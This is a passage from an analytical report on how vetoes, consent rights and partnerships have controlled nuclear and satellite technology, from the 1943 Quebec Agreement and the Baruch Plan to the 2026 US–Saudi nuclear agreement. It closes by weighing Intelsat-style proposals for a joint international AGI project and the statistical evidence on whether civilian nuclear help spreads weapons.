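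The 1985 agreement with China postponed the decision on reprocessing. If either country wanted to reprocess material covered by the agreement, the two would hold talks and consider the plan favourably. Critics doubted that a duty to consider a request favourably amounted to a veto. Congress approved the agreement but barred exports until the President had certified that they would serve only peaceful purposes and reported on China's non-proliferation policies. Congress added sanctions after the Tiananmen Square killings, and the agreement was not implemented until 1998. Congress's conditions restricted nuclear trade with China much more than the consent clause did. A new agreement replaced the 1985 one in 2015.

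In 2008 India received advance consent to reprocess fuel, but only in a new national plant under IAEA safeguards. A 2010 arrangement covered two such plants and gave American officials the right to visit them and check their security. A third plant would need fresh approval. So far these terms have mattered less than either side expected, because no American company has sold India a reactor since the agreement.

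The United Arab Emirates (UAE) went furthest, in a 2009 agreement that a State Department spokesman called "the gold standard". The UAE promised not to enrich or reprocess on its territory, whoever supplied the material or equipment. If it breaks the promise, the United States can end cooperation and demand its supplies back. The UAE also had to bring the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force before it could receive American exports. This voluntary addition to a country's safeguards helps inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work.

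Other buyers have been slow to make the same promise. The Obama administration decided in 2013 not to demand it from everyone, and Vietnam's 2014 agreement only states an intention to rely on the international fuel market. Under a side document, the UAE's terms should be no less favourable than those of other Middle Eastern countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026). If one of its neighbours gets better terms, the UAE can ask for talks about matching them.

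### What the Saudi agreement says about enrichment

American and Saudi officials had discussed nuclear cooperation since 2008, and the talks repeatedly stalled over enrichment, reprocessing and the Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia wanted to produce its own fuel, but Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had given the United States reason to worry in 2018, when he said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible".

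The American and Saudi governments announced a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement on 22 July 2026. Chris Wright, the American Energy Secretary, signed it on 20 July and the Saudi energy minister signed it on 22 July, according to *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026). The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that opposes the deal, quotes the agreement's main provisions in a published analysis.

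Under the agreement, the two countries will first jointly study for two years whether uranium enrichment makes commercial sense. Saudi Arabia may then enrich uranium covered by the agreement only if both governments agree in writing. The limit would be 5% uranium-235, the level for ordinary power stations, but the two governments could raise it to 20% after a second study.

Uranium enriched to 5% has already had most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, and by Holdren's method, uranium enriched to 20% has had about 90% of it.

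The agreement could also lead to the first transfer of American enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons. Press reports describe a "black box", a plant that Americans would build and run while keeping Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. The Arms Control Association doubts that this would keep the technology secret for long, because Saudi regulators and IAEA inspectors would need some information about the plant. Saudi Arabia might also seize the plant if relations broke down. Even if Saudi engineers could not learn to make the centrifuges themselves, the plant might produce a good deal of enriched uranium before it failed.

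Two side letters on how to carry out the agreement remain secret. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study recommends against enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another supplier after ten years. The NPT already allows Saudi Arabia to do this, and an American consent right would not cover foreign centrifuges filled with foreign uranium, although critics treat the provision as a loophole. If the report is right, the ten-year wait is more than the law requires but a much smaller concession than the UAE made.

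### Inspections without the Additional Protocol

Congress had tried to make the Additional Protocol a normal condition. Under a 2019 law, if a new partner lacks the protocol, the President must submit a report explaining why the agreement serves national security, then wait 90 days before sending Congress the required assessment of the agreement. The administration sent its report in November 2025. Among the countries with American agreements in force, only Argentina and Brazil have no Additional Protocol.

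Saudi Arabia does have a standard safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA monitors the nuclear material the kingdom declares. In place of the protocol, the two governments drew up a separate safeguards agreement that the IAEA would carry out. The IAEA's board must approve it before any joint nuclear work begins.

| | Additional Protocol | US–Saudi safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Places covered | The whole nuclear programme, including mines, laboratories and centrifuge workshops | Sites of US–Saudi cooperation |
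| Short-notice visits | Yes | Yes, with 24 hours' notice, or two if inspectors are already on the site |
| Suspected secret sites | Inspectors can request access | The IAEA and the two governments consult about what to do |
| Information | Research, mining and relevant imports across the country | Work at the covered sites, trade under the agreement and a ten-year fuel plan |

The separate agreement should be good at detecting anyone who takes uranium out of a joint plant. It would do little to find a secret plant elsewhere, which the protocol was designed to do. Inspectors missed most of Iraq's weapons programme before 1991 because they visited only the sites Iraq declared. Centrifuge plants are small enough to hide, so this gap is serious even if the covered sites are perfectly guarded.

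The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, has called the inspection terms satisfactory, according to AsiaOne's *US Senate turns away effort to reject Trump's nuclear deal* (2026). His opinion deserves weight because his staff would do the inspecting. But his agency can only apply terms that states will sign, and it is better off with some inspections than with none.

### The arguments for and against the deal

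The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promised jobs, exports and "the highest standards" of non-proliferation. Supporters in the Senate argued more from competition. Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the foreign relations committee, said that Saudi Arabia would buy from China if the United States refused. He had said in November 2025 that any Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard.

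Risch is probably right about reactors. Companies from China, France, South Korea and Russia had qualified to bid for the first two Saudi plants, and no American company had. But neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, although both already cooperate with the country. Both also belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 exporting states whose guidelines make the Additional Protocol, or an adequate substitute, a condition for selling enrichment technology. The guidelines are not binding, but Russia also has a commercial reason to follow them, since it prefers to sell a reactor with a lifetime supply of fuel.

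Opponents worry about what Saudi Arabia might do and about what other countries will now demand. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, argued that each country with enrichment technology increases the risk of another nuclear-armed state. The UAE can ask to renegotiate its own promise. The administration wants at least 20 new nuclear agreements by January 2029, and future partners could ask for the same terms. Statistical studies disagree about whether civilian nuclear help makes a weapon programme more likely, but few civilian exports are as useful to such a programme as enrichment technology.

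Earlier administrations insisted on stricter terms for more than a decade and got neither the terms nor the sale. Supporters can fairly say that the agreement admits some inspectors who would otherwise have no right to be there. That reasonably justifies selling reactors without the protocol, but it does little to justify offering enrichment as well, because the United States could have excluded enrichment without losing much that American companies were ready to sell.

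### Congress's review of the Saudi agreement

The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026. On 8 December the Senate voted 50 to 49 against advancing a resolution of disapproval, as Zengerle (2026) reported in *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*. Three Republicans, Rand Paul, Susan Collins and John Kennedy, voted with the Democrats. One Democrat, Chris Murphy, was absent after a stroke. His vote for the motion would have tied the Senate 50–50, and a tied motion fails unless the Vice President votes for it.

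The vote was less close than it looks. A resolution would also have had to pass the House, and opponents would then have needed 67 senators, if all 100 voted, to override the President's veto. They had 49, or 50 with Murphy.

The agreement is due to take effect on 14 December, but first the two governments must exchange notes confirming that they have met its requirements. President Trump can therefore still hold it up, and he may. The day after the announcement he wrote that the deal was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel, although the text has no such condition. Saudi Arabia has long said it would join only if Israel agreed to a clear path to a Palestinian state, so Trump's condition may delay the deal longer than any demand about uranium has.

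Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and the resolution's sponsors plan to return to the subject. The new Congress could use legislation, oversight and budgets to make the agreement harder to carry out, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). For example, it could bar exports until Saudi Arabia adopts the Additional Protocol, much as an earlier Congress did with China. The President could veto such a law too, unless Congress attached it to spending he needed. Until fiscal year 2025, Congress used spending bills this way to restrict government export finance for nuclear sales to Saudi Arabia.

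### The dispute over fuel for Tarapur

India gave the American system its hardest test. In 1963 the United States agreed to sell India all the enriched uranium it would need for 30 years to run two reactors that General Electric was to build at Tarapur, near Bombay. India agreed to use no other enriched uranium in the reactors and accepted safeguards there. It also needed American consent before it could reprocess the spent fuel.

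The plutonium for India's test of May 1974 came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use these supplies peacefully, and it called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Section 123 now rules out that argument by forbidding any nuclear explosive, including one described as peaceful.

The 1978 law also changed the terms for Tarapur. From 1980 the United States would send fuel only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear plants. India refused, arguing that Congress could not rewrite a contract the two governments had signed 15 years earlier. In May 1980 all five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to license two shipments totalling about 38 tonnes.

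The law let the President overrule the NRC, and Jimmy Carter did so in June. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan six months earlier, and he did not want to lose India's goodwill over a fuel delivery. Congress could still have vetoed the shipments, because the Supreme Court had not yet weakened that power. The House voted 298 to 98 to block them, but the Senate allowed them by 48 to 46.

The dispute continued over later shipments. In 1982 Ronald Reagan and Indira Gandhi agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. India kept the safeguards at Tarapur and did not have to accept them anywhere else. After the French arrangement ended, China and later Russia supplied the fuel.

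The threat to cut off fuel therefore failed to change India's nuclear policy. India never accepted safeguards on all its plants, and it tested weapons again in 1998. It could run Tarapur on fuel from other suppliers, and its weapon programme used none of the fuel the United States was threatening to withhold. The narrower US right to consent to reprocessing was more effective. India argued that the United States had lost its say over the spent fuel by breaking the contract, but it kept that fuel in storage under safeguards for decades instead of reprocessing it. In 2006 Congress passed a law that let the President waive, for India alone, the safeguards condition that had caused the dispute.

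### The Quebec Agreement of 1943

Britain and the United States had tried a more direct veto during the Second World War, over the bomb itself. In August 1943 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed a secret agreement in Quebec to combine their countries' atomic work. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it with a third country without each other's consent.

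Britain gave its consent on 4 July 1945, at a meeting in Washington of the committee that ran the partnership. That was 12 days before the first test and about a month before Hiroshima. British leaders debated it little. The Americans had built the bomb and were doing most of the fighting against Japan, so a refusal would have been extraordinary. Nobody knows whether it would have stopped them.

The consent clause was still in force in 1946, when American diplomats argued at the United Nations that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a country that built a bomb. Few members of Congress knew that the clause let Britain veto American use of the bomb. Senior senators were furious when they learned of it in 1947. Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican who chaired the foreign relations committee, wanted the clause removed before Congress voted on aid to rebuild Europe.

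Britain gave up its veto over American use of atomic bombs in January 1948. It also let the United States have all the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo for two years, in return for a limited exchange of technical information. The United States formally gave up a veto too, but this made no difference because Britain had no bombs. Britain needed American money and information far more than a right it would probably never use. The wartime agreement also gave it a weak basis for insisting on that right, because it was a secret promise between Roosevelt, who had died, and Churchill, who was out of office, and the Senate had never approved it.

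### Two keys for the Thor missiles

Six months later, American bombers began arriving at British airfields during the Berlin crisis. Britain had no formal say over their use and spent several years trying to regain one. In January 1952 Churchill and President Truman stated publicly that using the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" in light of the circumstances at the time. They did not specify what would happen if there were only minutes to decide.

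Between 1959 and 1963 the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated 60 American Thor missiles in eastern England, each with a nuclear warhead and a range of about 2,400 kilometres. Britain owned the missiles, but the United States kept the warheads because American law did not allow it to give them away. Under a 1958 agreement, the two governments had to decide jointly to launch the missiles. Two keys provided a physical control. An RAF officer needed one to launch the missile, and an American officer needed the other to arm the warhead.

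With two keys, neither government had to trust the other to consult it before launching, because an armed missile could be launched only if both acted. The Quebec clause relied on trust, since an American crew could have dropped the bomb whether or not Britain had agreed.

The system still depended on people to guard the keys. The American officers at a Thor site worked on a base full of British servicemen, who could presumably have taken a key by force. Congress worried more about this risk in other allied countries, where a coup seemed more likely than in Britain. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that someone who seized a weapon would still need a code from the United States to use it.

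When American cruise missiles arrived at Greenham Common in 1983, Britain could have had its own key if it had bought the missiles. Margaret Thatcher's government decided that a second key was not worth the price, and relied on the joint decision promised in 1952.

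## Partnerships: joint ownership, shared supply and the deciding vote

A partnership controls access to a technology by sharing it. The most ambitious such plan, for atomic energy, failed in 1946, but more modest partnerships have lasted for decades.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. The committee relied on five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential member. Their plan, the US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), is usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

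The consultants proposed that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own every dangerous operation in the world. Any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the Authority would then be illegal whatever its purpose, and inspectors would only have to find it. The consultants rejected a ban policed by inspectors because the same plant can produce material for power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what its owner intended.

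They called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems in making a bomb, which are getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium, and building the weapon. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces the chapter that divides up the field:

| For the Authority alone | Open to countries and companies, mostly under licence |
|---|---|
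| Mining and refining uranium | Radioactive tracers for medicine and science |
| Enriching uranium | Small research reactors |
| Making plutonium and separating it from spent fuel | Power reactors running on "denatured" fuel |
| Research on atomic explosives | Other research |

The partnership therefore included a licensing system. The Authority would lease fuel to the licensed reactors but still own it, so its staff would have a reason to visit. The consultants thought engineers who helped run a reactor would notice more than inspectors who only checked it. They also thought an organisation that did its own research would attract better staff.

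Denatured fuel was a weak point in the plan. The consultants believed that mixing in another isotope would make uranium or plutonium useless for bombs, and that reversing this would take a major technical effort. They were wrong about plutonium, and modern centrifuges have made denaturing much easier to reverse for uranium. They did expect the line between safe and dangerous to move, and wanted the Authority to lead the research so that it would learn of any change first.

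The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, others could do the same, so none would gain a lasting advantage. But the American negotiator Bernard Baruch later estimated that a country might build a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, compared with several years if it started from nothing.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

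President Truman chose Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and changed the plan in several ways. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of countries that broke the agreement. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such a punishment. Baruch wanted them to give up that right in atomic matters. He also left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

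The order of the steps mattered at least as much. The United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of its existing ones only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners survey its uranium well before that. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have pulled out halfway, after learning a great deal but before giving up much.

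Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. Under this plan, the United States would have lost its main counterweight to the much larger Soviet army and would have had no good way to check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

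On 30 December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, which never adopted it.

### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe describe the Baruch Plan's failure as "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from his files showing that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, just after his foreign minister told him that the Americans were criticising the Soviet position for lacking one. This looks more like an attempt to win the argument than a change of policy. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain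 Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Truman refused to give up American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build any, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Even two more trusting governments would have struggled to agree, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed Soviet military secrets, and any sequence of steps would have left one side vulnerable before the other.

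Baruch's fight over the veto probably made less difference. Henry Wallace, then Secretary of Commerce, argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others could act against it, and even go to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. If he was right, Baruch spent much of the negotiation on a point of little practical value. Conceding it would have made the talks friendlier, but Stalin would still have wanted a bomb.

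### What members gave and got

Later partnerships asked their members to give up much less. None tried to own every dangerous activity in the world.

| Partnership | What members gave | What they got | Who could block a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 1957 | Money, some nuclear material, and access for inspectors to the projects it helped | Technical help, training and fuel | No single country on the board, though suppliers chose what to supply |
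| Urenco, 1971 | Centrifuge designs, money and a promise not to help other countries get the bomb | Enriched uranium without depending on the United States, and profits | Each of the three governments |
| IAEA fuel bank, stocked in 2019 | Donors gave about $150 million and Kazakhstan provided the site | A reserve for countries whose supplier cuts them off | The IAEA's director general, under fixed conditions |
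| Intelsat, 1964 | Capital in proportion to expected use | Satellite links, a return on the money and free use of inventions | The United States alone, or Western Europe acting together on some matters |

### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower made the proposal that became known as Atoms for Peace, under which the nuclear powers would give some of their uranium to a new international agency to distribute for peaceful use. The Soviet Union already had the bomb, so Eisenhower did not try to revive international ownership. The IAEA began work in 1957 with a simpler bargain, in which countries received help with nuclear technology and let inspectors check that they used it peacefully.

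Sharing nuclear fuel through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) never worked well. The United States offered the agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but most customers bought directly from a supplier government. Direct sales also suited the suppliers, who earned political credit and could insist on their own consent rights. No country had a veto on the IAEA's board, but a supplier could keep control of its uranium without one by not supplying it through the agency.

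The inspections lasted much longer and expanded greatly after 1970, when the NPT began requiring its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

### Urenco

In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a treaty to develop centrifuges together. Each had its own designs, and none wanted to depend on American enriched uranium. They set up Urenco, and each country's side held a third of it. A committee of the three governments supervises it and decides unanimously on matters such as secrecy and the transfer of technology, so each government has a veto.

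The Netherlands used this position in the late 1970s, when Urenco had a contract to supply fuel to Brazil. Members of the Dutch parliament wanted stricter controls on the plutonium that would form in the fuel, and their objections delayed the contract. But Britain and West Germany wanted the sale, and the Dutch government eventually let it proceed. A partner that objects can lose its influence if the others are willing to go ahead without it.

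### How A. Q. Khan took the centrifuge designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an engineering firm in Amsterdam in 1972. The firm worked for Urenco's Dutch partner, and Khan soon visited the enrichment plant at Almelo without the proper clearance. In late 1974 he spent 16 days there translating German documents about an advanced centrifuge. He had already written to Pakistan's prime minister offering to help build a bomb.

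Dutch officials became suspicious of Khan, and in October 1975 his employer moved him to less sensitive work. Two months later he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that made the parts. Pakistan was producing weapon-grade uranium by the mid-1980s. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

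The leak crossed borders because the partners had pooled their work. Khan got German designs from a Dutch site, so good security in Germany could not have protected them. Each extra partner or contractor adds another chance of a leak. If each of *n* firms independently has a probability *p* of leaking the designs in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With a 1% risk at each firm, ten firms give a 9.6% chance of a leak every year, and 30 firms give 26%.

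Secrets can also leak from national projects. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, but so did Theodore Hall, an American. Partnerships can reduce the risk by sharing the product while keeping the technology secret. For example, Urenco's plant in New Mexico supplies American power companies, but its centrifuges come from Europe and the Americans do not get the know-how to make them.

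### The fuel bank

Sharing fuel is safer than sharing centrifuges, provided that customers trust the supplier. Iran had reason to distrust Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company. In the 1970s the shah's government bought an indirect 10% stake in the company and lent $1 billion towards its plant, but Iran received no enriched uranium from Eurodif after the revolution of 1979.

The IAEA created its fuel bank to solve this problem by keeping a reserve that no single supplier controls. In 2006 the investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative if governments contributed another $100 million, and they did. The IAEA filled the bank, which is in Kazakhstan, in 2019. It holds 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in centrifuges. This contains about 60 tonnes of uranium, enough to supply one large reactor for roughly three years.

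A country can buy from the IAEA's fuel bank at the market price if a political dispute has cut off its supply and it cannot get fuel elsewhere. It must also have IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, with no unresolved questions about those safeguards. The director general decides whether the country qualifies, so the board does not vote on each request and a rival government cannot easily block it.

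These conditions exclude the countries that worry suppliers most. India would not have qualified during the Tarapur dispute, nor Iran during its long disputes with inspectors. The bank may still make a country that qualifies less inclined to build its own enrichment plant, though it does not require any country to give up that option. No country seems to have drawn on the bank so far, but since it is meant as insurance, that is weak evidence of whether it works.

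### Intelsat's voting rule

Intelsat owned the first global system of communications satellites. The United States was well ahead in the technology and could have built the system alone, but it wanted to win friends in the Cold War and needed other countries to allow ground stations. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the founding treaty of 1964. It gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the costs:

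| Member | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Other Western European countries, together | 9.9 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |

Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, which the United States had by itself. Fourteen important matters, including the choice of satellites, budgets and charges, needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 more. The United States started with 61 votes, so these matters initially needed at least 73.5.

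The rule did not mention a veto, but the United States had one. All the other members together had 39 votes, far short of 73.5. In any weighted vote out of 100, a member has a veto if:

100 − its own votes < the votes needed to pass

No other single country met this test. The United States needed only 12.5 votes from others, and 30.6 were available even without Britain. Western Europe as a whole did have a veto, because without its 30.5 votes only 8.5 were available to the United States.

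The treaty weakened that European veto for some decisions. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days on the satellites for the first global system, or on certain budgets, contracts and launches, the extra votes needed fell from 12.5 to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes between them. Europe could delay these decisions for 60 days but not stop them if those three countries sided with the United States. On other important matters, such as charges, Europe's veto was permanent.

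New members diluted everyone's votes, but the treaty limited their combined share to 17%. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 61 × 0.83 = 50.6. The other members would then have had 49.4 votes, well below the 63.1 needed for an important decision. The combined vote of Canada, Australia and Japan would have fallen to about 7.1, so even with their support the United States would have needed at least one more member to pass an important decision that a united Europe opposed.

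Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that members settled most matters unanimously. The votes may still have mattered, because members who know they will lose a vote have good reason to compromise first. The American advantage was temporary. The treaty promised a permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%.

### Proposals for a joint AI project

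Forethought, a research organisation, thinks Intelsat could be a model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. It argues that Intelsat gave the United States most of the control and its allies a real say, and took only two years to set up because a small group negotiated a temporary agreement first.

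Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) later gave a more detailed sketch, which its author describes as tentative. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would stop training frontier models outside the project unless the project approved. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%.

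The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. By the test above, the United States would have a veto on these too, because everyone else would hold at most 48% of the votes. It might have more power than intended, because companies would get shares without votes. If they bought the full 23% and all the other shares carried votes, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%. It would then meet the two-thirds requirement alone and need only the agreement of five other founders.

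In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Access to advanced chips would be the main reason to join. Belfield expects such a project to be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or country, but concedes that the case for it weakens if frontier AI stops needing huge amounts of computing power.

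Both plans would concentrate a powerful technology in one project, and whoever controlled it might be able to dominate everyone else. Forethought replies that several democracies would watch one another more closely than one government would watch itself. Its sketch puts half the computing power outside the United States, gives the leaders of each founding country a switch that can shut down the data centres, and divides the encrypted model weights so that six founders must agree to unlock them.

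These safeguards resemble the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of spreading plants among countries, but would probably be harder to rely on. The weights have to be unlocked somewhere before anyone can use the model, and a government that copied them at that moment would no longer need its partners. It could also try to disable the switches on its own territory. The safeguards would make a takeover slower and more visible, but this helps only if the other founders notice in time.

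The other main objection is that a US-led project could provoke China to race against it. Forethought replies that pooling resources could give the project a lead large enough that it could slow down at dangerous moments. Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. China could also join, though not as a founder.

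The reply about a lead is weaker than it looks. To get that lead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and the author accepts that this would make AGI arrive sooner. A rival that sees this may speed up before it believes any promise of restraint. The United States made a similar offer in 1946, to share the benefits of nuclear technology while keeping its lead until the last stage, and Stalin carried on building a bomb.

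A joint AI project would also need companies' support. In the 1960s the American government controlled every American rocket that could launch a satellite, whereas companies now own most AI chips and develop most leading models. Allies have more leverage than they had then, because the chip industry depends on firms in Taiwan and the Netherlands. That may get them better terms, but it could also make negotiations slower than Intelsat's. The agreements that let American officials test companies' models are also partnerships, but they are far less ambitious and involve no shared ownership.

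### Vetoes and partnerships compared

Partners usually learn more than officials who hold only a veto. Urenco's governments can see its plans before it builds anything, while CFIUS has to search for deals that nobody has reported. But a government that helps run one enrichment plant learns little about secret plants elsewhere. Partnerships can also leak information, as when A. Q. Khan took Urenco centrifuge designs to Pakistan.

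Once the law provides for a veto, a government can use it much faster than it can set up a partnership. CFIUS can open a review of a deal at once, whereas partners must first agree on money, votes and secrecy. Intelsat took two years even though its dominant member was in a hurry, and the fuel bank took 13 years from Buffett's offer to its first delivery. A government that discovers an urgent danger will rarely have time to create a partnership, although an existing one may give it earlier warning.

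Vetoes and partnerships last only as long as the other side needs something. American influence over Tarapur faded when India found other fuel, and Intelsat lost importance as regional satellites and undersea cables took its customers. Partnerships have some extra protection because members who left would lose their investment and their supply. The Urenco partnership has survived for more than 50 years, while Britain gave up its wartime veto over the American bomb after less than five.

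In a partnership, the overseer is more likely to come to share the interests of those it oversees. A government that earns money from a project, or has staked its reputation on it, has a reason to overlook problems. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants wanted one body to both develop and police atomic energy, because they thought only developers would understand it well enough. Congress gave the AEC both jobs in the United States, but separated them in 1974. Officials with a veto can also lose sight of the danger, as the bargaining over US Steel showed, but they do not need the project to succeed. A government that joins an AI project to learn about it would therefore do better to give the power to stop it to a separate body that has access to the project's test results but no share of its profits.

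## Whether controls slowed the spread of dangerous technology

Nuclear weapons offer the longest record of whether licences, vetoes and partnerships keep a dangerous technology from spreading. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Only four had it at the time, and the number has since grown to nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

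Kennedy was arguing for a test ban treaty, so he had some reason to dwell on the worst case. The difference is also not necessarily due to controls. Countries under American protection had less need of a bomb, an explanation supported by a statistical study by Bleek and Lorber that Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) cite. Bombs are also expensive, and the NPT made it disreputable to seek one. According to Bell (2023), the United States did more than threaten sanctions. It also persuaded reluctant states to join the NPT, worked with the Soviet Union to build the system of controls, and persuaded Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the weapons they inherited. Many of these efforts overlapped, so it is hard to say how much any one achieved.

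### Whether civilian help spreads the bomb

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) assembled a data set of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. His statistical tests showed that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced a security threat, and more likely to succeed. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk, so he concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, he cited as examples India's 1974 test and Iraq, which probably meant to use a French-supplied reactor for military purposes before Israel bombed it in 1981.

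The main difficulty is telling whether civilian nuclear agreements make weapons programmes more likely. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to sign such agreements, because they bring training, equipment and an innocent explanation for both. Agreements would then tend to come before weapons programmes even if the help made no difference.

Hymans (2011) argued that foreign help can even set a weapons programme back. His case was Yugoslavia, where scientists with foreign training and contacts found it easier to leave the country. One case cannot establish how common this is, but it shows that the number of agreements a government has signed is a poor measure of what it can build.

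The most direct challenge came from the political scientist Nicholas Miller. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked at power reactors instead of agreements, because more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements about nuclear power and never started building a reactor. He took every country in every year from 1954 to 2000 and checked whether it started seeking a bomb the following year. The number of starts in this table follows from his rates:

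| Power reactors in the country | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None running | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| At least one running | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None running or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| At least one running or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

Richer and more industrial countries are more likely both to build reactors and to be able to build bombs, which may explain why the last two rows seem to support Fuhrmann. When Miller allowed for these differences between countries, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 1.4 times as high in countries with a reactor running or under construction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of his nine statistical models, nuclear energy was associated with a slightly lower risk.

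These results rest on 15programme starts. If countries with a running reactor had started programmes at the same rate as the others, there would have been about 1.5 starts among them. There was one (Argentina), and we can learn little from that difference. The higher rate in the last row also depends heavily on Iran, which had stopped work on its reactor when it began its weapons programme. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited power, but he points out that a large effect should still have produced a large estimate, and it did not.

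Miller's results on which countries acquired nuclear weapons are even less reliable. Four of the nine countries that had a nuclear energy programme while they pursued a weapon succeeded (44%), compared with three of the eight that had none (38%). If North Korea is counted as having a programme, because an American-led consortium briefly worked on a power reactor there, the rates become 50% and about 29%. With so few cases, researchers can find a pattern for almost anything, and Miller cites a count of more than 30 supposedly significant predictors of proliferation.

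Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied help from the IAEA itself, which runs technical cooperation projects in medicine and farming as well as nuclear power. They found that countries receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, such as work on uranium or reactor fuel, were more likely to seek weapons. They tried to separate this from the effect of bilateral help, but they faced the same difficulty as Fuhrmann, because governments choose which projects to ask for. If the effect is real, it is awkward for the IAEA, which also inspects nuclear programmes.

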